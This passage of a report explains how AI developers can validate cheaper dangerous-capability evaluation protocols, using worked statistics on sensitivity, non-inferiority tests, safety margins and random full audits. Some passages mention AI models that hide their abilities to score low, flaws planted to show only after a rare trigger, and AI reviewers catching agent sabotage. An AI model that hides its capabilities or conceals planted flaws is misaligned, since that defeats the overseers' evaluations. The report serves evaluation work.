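Comparing each version with the last one that had a full assessment prevents this. The second update would then show a gain of six points. Google DeepMind's framework uses this comparison, and the EU code appears to have the same effect, because a new model can't normally serve as a reference until it has completed the full process. Anthropic compares a new model with all models whose risks it has publicly analysed, including in a system card, the report on tests that accompanies a release. A brief analysis in a system card could therefore raise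 the baseline for the next model before the next Risk Report.

#### A weaker model can be more dangerous for the same money

A smaller model with lower scores isn't always safer. Suppose a large model succeeds at an attack in 5% of attempts, while a smaller one succeeds in 3% but costs a tenth as much per attempt. If attempts are independent and failures don't alert the target, an attacker who can afford ten attempts with the large model has about a 40% chance of at least one success. The same money buys 100 attempts with the small model, which raises the chance to about 95%.

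On a benchmark that gives each model the same number of attempts, the smaller one would meet the EU code's condition on scores. The developer would have to recognise lower cost as a difference that increases the risk. Comparing the models at equal cost as well as equal attempts would reveal the problem and require only a few more runs of the cheaper model.

### What repeating every test would cost

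Developers can reply that a rule against reuse would make assessments worse. Suppose a company's evaluators have time for six full assessments a year, and the company releases two new models and 20 minor updates. If they divided their time equally, each release would get about 27% of the time a full assessment takes, even the two new models, which most need a thorough one. If they instead screened all 22 releases first, spending 5% of the time of a full assessment on each, the screening would take as long as 1.1 full assessments. They could then fully assess both new models and nearly three of the updates.

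The EU code reflects this reasoning. Its principle of proportionality ties the degree of scrutiny to the risk, and developers don't have to repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Repeated testing would also add work for outside evaluators, who are already scarce. If a team spends a week confirming that a minor update changed nothing, it has less time to test a model with new abilities.

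This is a good argument for reusing results from the slow, labor-intensive parts of an assessment, but a much weaker one for skipping the automated parts. An eight-week laboratory trial or a long audit takes people away from other work. A set of automated hacking tests is cheap to run, as AISI's figures showed, and needs little staff time once it exists. A developer can repeat tests like these for every update, with the tools and token budget that users will have, and reserve its few experts for updates where the results have changed.

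The reply also depends on minor updates being identified correctly. A developer who wants to release quickly has an incentive to call an update minor, and the evaluators who could disagree may never see the model. The EU code partly addresses this by requiring the developer to justify its claim of similarity in its report to the AI Office. Officials can then examine the evidence even if no outside evaluator has tested the model, but they see it only around the time of release, or in some cases up to 15 business days later.

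## How to validate a cheaper protocol

Before relying on a light protocol, a developer should find out how often its verdict differs from the full protocol's. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers on shrinking benchmarks and concluded that no one reduction is safe for all benchmarks. The number of items a test needs depends partly on how small a difference evaluators want to detect and how often they can accept being wrong.

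The example in this section is a hacking evaluation with 71 exercises. Each model attempts every exercise five times, for 355 attempts in all. The full protocol allows 50 million tokens per attempt and the light one 2.5 million, the same two caps that AISI compared. The developer considers a model dangerous if it succeeds in at least half of its attempts under the full protocol. This threshold and the models' scores are invented.

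### The procedure

1. Name the decision that the protocol will serve, such as clearing a model for release or choosing which training checkpoints to examine more closely.
2. State the largest acceptable loss of sensitivity before seeing any results.
3. Run the light and full versions on the same models and keep everything else the same. Ling and colleagues advise using the same graders, prompts, sampling settings and agent software in both, because changing any of these can also change the scores.
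4. Include known-positive models, and count how many each version catches.
5. Where the two versions disagree near the threshold, read the runs to find out why.
6. Test the light protocol on models newer than those used to design it.
7. Once the light protocol is in use, keep running full assessments on a random share of the models it clears.

A developer who plans several shortcuts should test each one separately and then all of them together, because the losses can add up. Three shortcuts that each preserve 95% of detections may together preserve only about 86%.

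The decision determines how much sensitivity the developer can give up. Take Kaur's regulator, who allows release only if the odds of danger after a clean result are 1 to 100 or lower. If 10% of models are dangerous, the odds start at 1 to 9. With a specificity of 90%, the protocol has to satisfy

$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{1-\text{sensitivity}}{0.9} \le \frac{1}{100}$$

The light protocol needs a sensitivity of at least 91.9%. If the full protocol's sensitivity is 95%, the light one's can be about three percentage points lower. If only 2% of models were dangerous, a sensitivity of 56% would be enough. Nobody knows the true share of dangerous models, so a cautious evaluator would use the highest plausible figure. The developer can accept a larger drop in sensitivity if the light protocol is only used to select checkpoints for closer examination and the full protocol is still run before release.

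### Why a high correlation is not enough

Developers may be tempted to point out that light and full scores are closely correlated. Here are the results for ten models, from oldest to newest:

| Model | Success rate at 50 million tokens | Success rate at 2.5 million tokens | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 5% | 1 |
| B | 10% | 8% | 2 |
| C | 15% | 12% | 3 |
| D | 19% | 14% | 5 |
| E | 24% | 18% | 6 |
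| F | 28% | 20% | 8 |
| G | 33% | 23% | 10 |
| H | 38% | 26% | 12 |
| I | 44% | 29% | 15 |
| J | 57% | 34% | 23 |

The light protocol ranks all ten models correctly, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.993, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. But it scores model J, the only dangerous one, on the safe side of the 50% threshold and so clears it. Its sensitivity is therefore zero, even though the two protocols agree on nine of ten verdicts.

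Correlation measures whether light and full scores rise and fall together. Halving every light score would not change the correlation, even though many more models would pass. The correlation also depends on which models evaluators include. If full scores are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and light scores differ from them by random errors of about five points, the correlation is about 0.98. If the errors are the same but all the full scores are between 45% and 55%, it drops to about 0.5. Adding a few very weak models therefore makes a light protocol look better without improving its verdicts near the threshold.

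Ling and colleagues warn that a smaller set of items can preserve the overall ranking of models but distort the gaps between them. Predicted scores, such as those of Zeng and Papailiopoulos, have the same weakness.

### Testing whether too much is lost

An ordinary significance test doesn't settle the matter either. It assumes that the two protocols are equally good until the data show otherwise, so a comparison that is too small to detect anything will seem to support the light one. A *non-inferiority test* assumes that the light protocol is unacceptably worse and requires evidence that it isn't. Let *d* be the light protocol's sensitivity minus the full protocol's, and Δ the largest acceptable loss. In the form used by *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), a paper on comparing prediction models, the two hypotheses are

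$$H_0: d \le -\Delta \qquad\qquad H_1: d > -\Delta$$

Evaluators accept the light protocol only if the lower confidence bound for *d* is above −Δ.

The comparison is more precise when it is *paired*, which means that both versions assess the same cases. Let *n* be the number of known-positive cases, *b* the number that only the full protocol catches, and *c* the number that only the light one catches. Then

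$$\hat d = \frac{c-b}{n} \qquad\qquad SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

and the lower bound, at 95% confidence, is

$$\hat d - 1.645 \times SE$$

Suppose experts have confirmed sabotage in 200 transcripts of AI agents at work. An AI model reviews each transcript several times under the full protocol and once under the light one. Both protocols catch 184 cases, only the full one catches another six, only the light one catches another two, and both miss eight. Sensitivity is therefore 95% for the full protocol and 93% for the light one. The estimated loss is two percentage points, with a standard error of 1.4 points and an upper confidence bound of 4.3 points. The light protocol passes if the developer can accept a loss of five points, but not if the limit is three.

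If each version were tested on a different set of 200 transcripts, the same two sensitivities would give a lower bound of −5.9 points, and the light version would fail even the five-point test. Pairing helps because a transcript that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other. Even with pairing, evaluators need about 275 known-positive cases for an 80% chance of ruling out a three-point loss, assuming the two versions are equally sensitive and disagree on 4% of cases.

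The formula is only approximate when there are few disagreements, and when there are none, it gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty. Before the full-scale run of *CoVeR* (2026), which compares a cheaper question-answering agent with a full-budget one, the researchers decided to exclude from their main tests any comparison in which the results didn't vary. They acknowledge that one of their pooled estimates, covering 2,911 questions, still included a dataset with almost no variation, which narrowed the interval. Tasks that all models solve, or that none do, can make two protocols look more alike than they are on the tasks that matter.

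#### Comparing both budgets in the same runs

Evaluators can test a token cap without running the light protocol separately, by taking the completed runs at 50 million tokens and counting only the successes that came within the first 2.5 million. According to *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents in hacking and cyber defence, claims about larger budgets are most credible when researchers impose the lower budget afterwards on the same run. The light version can then never succeed where the full one failed, so *c* is zero and every disagreement is a lost success. The method is valid only if the model would have worked the same way under the lower cap. If the software tells models how many tokens they have left, they may pace themselves, so evaluators need separate runs.

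In the example, the developer might apply the non-inferiority test to success rates and accept a loss of up to five points. If it pools the five oldest models and treats every run as independent, the average loss is 3.4 points and the lower bound is about −4.1, so the light protocol passes. But these models' success rates had little room to fall, since model A succeeds in only 6% of runs even with the full budget. Model J's success rate falls by 23 points, so the developer should test the newest and strongest models separately. Runs of the same exercise also tend to have similar results, so it should calculate the uncertainty from differences between exercises, not between single runs.

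AISI validated optstop, its program for ending repeated tests early, by running it in *shadow mode* on nine tests (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). Each test ran to the end while optstop recorded where it would have stopped. Almost all of the tests had 2,000 runs. The shortened results differed from the full ones by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. Pilditch also compared the two sets of results item by item to check for bias.

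The lowest success rate in these tests was about 5%, so they never triggered the program's safeguard for rates below 1%, which Pilditch tested separately. An evaluator looking for rare successes would need to validate the program at low success rates too. AISI suggests that other evaluators try it first on a finished evaluation and then in shadow mode, and let it stop live runs only once they are satisfied with the results.

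### How many known-positive models are enough

If a protocol's sensitivity is *s*, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent known-positive cases is *s*ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is above 90%, evaluators need enough cases that a protocol with exactly 90% would catch them all no more than 5% of the time:

$$0.90^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.90} \approx 28.4$$

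They therefore need 29 cases with no misses, or 59 to show that sensitivity is above 95%. Every miss raises the number.

| Sensitivity to be shown | Cases needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Evaluators have to choose the number of cases in advance. If they keep adding cases after a miss until the overall result looks good enough, the stated confidence no longer holds.

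Testing a grader on this many cases is manageable, because each case is one answer or transcript. For a screen or an audit, each case is a whole model, and nobody is likely to have 29 independent dangerous models. Few companies train frontier models, and successive models from one company have much in common, so a protocol that misses one may miss the next for the same reason. Ten checkpoints from one training run may provide little more evidence than a single checkpoint.

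Models with natural flaws are especially scarce, because a developer that discovers a serious flaw will normally try to remove it and has little reason to give outsiders the flawed version. A model trained to help make pathogens would be dangerous to store or share. Models known to be capable of hacking are easier to find, since several released models can now complete difficult simulated attacks.

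#### Planted flaws

Researchers can make more known-positive models by planting flaws, as they do in auditing games. They then know what an assessment should find, and they can produce as many versions as they can afford. But planted flaws, such as the habits that Gupta and colleagues planted to test Bloom, may be easier to find than flaws that arise by accident in ordinary training. Accidental flaws may be weaker, appear only in unusual circumstances, or take a form nobody has thought to describe.

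A planted flaw can also be harder to find than a natural one, because researchers can train a model to conceal it or to show it only after a rare trigger. They can't say which natural flaws a planted one resembles until they have found some natural ones. A light protocol is probably not good enough if it misses a simple planted flaw that the full protocol catches. If it catches 59 planted flaws, that shows high sensitivity to flaws planted in that way, but is weaker evidence about other flaws. Evaluators can make the test more informative by planting flaws in several ways and having a separate team look for them.

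#### When the full protocol is wrong too

When a light protocol is checked against the full one, a dangerous model that both miss counts as agreement. Suppose the light protocol catches 95% of the dangerous models that the full one catches, and no others. If the full protocol catches only 80% of all dangerous models, the light one catches 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%, but a developer who treated the full protocol as infallible would report 95%.

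In the hacking example, a light protocol that perfectly matched the result at 50 million tokens would still understate what real models can do, because their scores were still rising at that point. AISI reports that the latest models scored higher with more than 100 million tokens.

The full version of a protocol can miss dangers, so it is an imperfect standard for judging the light version. Models with a danger known from another source help to solve this problem. Researchers may have planted the danger themselves, or it may have been discovered in real use after the model passed its assessment. Evaluators can also keep older models and retest them when better methods appear. If the newer methods find a danger that both versions missed, the earlier estimate of sensitivity was too high. When only the light version reports a danger, evaluators should check whether it is real before calling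 it a false alarm, because the full version may have missed it.

### What a lower cut-off can and cannot repair

When a light protocol gives lower scores than the full one, the developer can add a *safety margin* by lowering the cut-off for the light score and running the full protocol on every model that reaches it. Suppose the largest gap between the light and full scores of models A to I is 15 points, so the developer lowers the cut-off from 50% to 35%. A new model, J, that scores 34% on the light protocol would pass without a full test, even though its full score would reach 50% if its gap were 16 points or more.

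The margin was too small because newer models gained more from the larger budget, as AISI found with real models. The developer would have noticed the growing gap if it had tested the light protocol on a newer model before adopting it, as in step 6. With model J included, the largest gap is 23 points and the cut-off falls to 27%. Models I and J then get full assessments, and the full protocol clears model I.

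The margin should also allow for chance. If attempts at the same exercise have a correlation of 0.5, the 355 runs provide about as much information as 118 independent ones. At a score of 27%, allowing for chance then adds almost seven percentage points to the margin, which lowers the cut-off to about 20%. Five of the ten models would need the full protocol, which reduces the saving considerably.

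A safety margin works well when the light protocol's shortfall is steady or has a known upper limit. If the shortfall keeps growing in ways nobody has measured, a larger margin can help only for a while. A margin also fails when dangerous and harmless models get the same score under the light protocol. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so at 2.5 million the strongest and weakest models would both have a success rate of zero, and the developer would have to send every model to the full protocol or none.

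Short runs could give a developer a sign that a new model needs the full protocol, but they wouldn't show which attacks the model can now carry out. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) studied an evaluation that normally takes five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run. Only 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. But new models also solved tasks that earlier ones hadn't, and it was hard to predict which ones.

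Reading the runs near the cut-off helps explain why the cheaper and full protocols disagree. If model J's extra successes came late in attacks that were going well, the token cap was too low. If they all came from one exercise with a faulty grader, the full protocol's score is wrong and there may be no danger to detect.

### Full assessments of a random share

A validation covers only the models it included, and later models may behave differently. The developer can check for this by running the full protocol on a random sample of the models that the light protocol has cleared. Without these checks, the developer would never learn what the light protocol had missed, because nobody would retest the models it cleared.

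Suppose a developer saves 100 checkpoints. The light protocol flags 20 for full assessment and clears the other 80. The developer then picks eight of the 80 at random and runs the full protocol on them too. Any dangerous checkpoint among the 80 has a one-in-ten chance of being picked. If one of the eight turns out to be dangerous, the best estimate is that about ten of the 80 are. If none does, the share of dangerous checkpoints among the 80 could still be as high as about 31%. If eight such rounds produced 64 clean results, that limit would fall below 5%, provided the models and the light protocol hadn't changed much between rounds.

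The developer should draw the sample after it has the light results, so that staff can't give the chosen models special treatment. It can also sample more heavily near the cut-off, where misses are most likely. If it picks half of the models there and 5% of the rest, each dangerous model found in the first group counts as two, and each one found in the second counts as 20. The low-scoring models still need some checks, since a model that hides its ability would score low.

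### Combining many cheap labels with a few expert ones

*Prediction-powered inference* uses a small random sample of reliable results to correct a large number of cheap ones. Suppose an AI model labels *N* transcripts as harmful (1) or harmless (0), and experts label a random *n* of them. With *f* as the AI label and *y* as the expert one, the estimated share of harmful transcripts is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

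The first term is the share that the AI model flags, and the second is its average error in the expert sample. The variance is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(y-f)}{n}$$

Cheap labels can make the first part very small. The second part is small when the AI model and the experts rarely disagree.

Suppose an AI model labels 10,000 transcripts and flags 12% as harmful. Experts label 400 of them and find that the model missed four harmful transcripts and wrongly flagged 20 harmless ones. The correction is (4 − 20)/400, or −4 points, which gives an estimate of 8% with a 95% interval of about 5.5% to 10.5%. Experts alone would have needed to label about 470 transcripts to get the same precision, so the 10,000 AI labels saved only about 70 expert labels. The method helps much more when the outcome is common. With the same number of disagreements and a true rate of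 40%, the combined estimate would be as precise as one from about 1,400 expert labels.

The amount of human labeling the method saves also depends on the quality of the cheap labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people 68% of the time when judging which of two chatbot answers they would prefer. If people prefer the first and second answers equally often, the formula from Dorner and colleagues limits the saving in human labels to about 13%. The researchers who tested GPT-5.2 also trained a program to predict when it would agree with people.

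The experts' sample has to be representative. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference gives biased results when the share of harmful cases differs between that sample and the large set. For example, if the judge has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity and the true harm rate is 50%, the method estimates 40% when only a quarter of the experts' sample is harmful and 60% when three quarters are. Evaluators who have deliberately added extra harmful cases should instead use the correction based on the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

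A developer can use the same formula with light protocol scores in place of AI labels and full protocol scores in place of expert labels. The developer averages the light scores of all its checkpoints, then adds the average of full score minus light score in a random sample of them. This corrects the average for the whole group, but the developer can't use it to tell whether a particular checkpoint is above the threshold.

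### Minimum informative budgets

Evaluators can also look for the smallest budget that still gives them the information they need. METR (July 2026) observed that a score at one fixed spending level is enough for most purposes if models reliably stop improving at a fairly low level of spending. Such a score is less useful if they keep improving as spending rises.

AISI is working on *minimum informative budgets*, which would turn this idea into a rule. These budgets depend on when a model's *reach* stops growing. McFadyen and colleagues measure reach as the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs, which excludes most lucky successes. They distinguish reach from reliability, which is how often the model solves the tasks within its reach.

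Suppose model J solves 24 of the 71 exercises at least twice with 2.5 million tokens, 35 with 10 million, and 41 with either 25 or 50 million. The number stops growing somewhere between 10 and 25 million tokens, so 25 million would be enough to find out which exercises the model can solve. With more than 25 million, it might still solve the same exercises more often, which would raise its success rate. In that case 25 million would be too little for a threshold stated as a success rate, like the one in this example.

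Reach can level off while rare successes keep appearing. With five attempts, a model that solves a task 10% of the time has only an 8% chance of solving it at least twice. Evaluators who want to know whether a model can ever carry out an attack would need more attempts or a less strict definition of reach.

A minimum budget also applies only to tasks of similar length. According to AISI, an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. The effect of a larger budget also depends on the type of work. In *Beyond Success Rate*, larger budgets raised success on the hacking benchmark Cybench but did not meaningfully improve results on a benchmark of defensive investigations, where agents had often already missed the key clue.

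To find the minimum budget, evaluators first have to run some models well above it, and they have to check again when stronger models appear. AISI is trying to forecast high-budget results from lower-budget runs, but still lists this as an open question.

For the hacking evaluation, a cut to 2.5 million tokens is not justified as a way to clear models, because AISI's results show that the newest ones gain a great deal from larger budgets. It would be justified only if they gained almost nothing, even on the longest exercises. The cut can be justified for screening checkpoints. At about $3,550 per model, based on what AISI paid, full assessments of 100 checkpoints would cost about $355,000. Suppose the developer ran the light protocol on all 100 and it flagged 20. Full assessments of those 20 and a random eight of the rest would cost about $99,000, plus the cost of the light runs. The developer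 should still use the full protocol on the version it plans to release, since the cut would save little on a single model.
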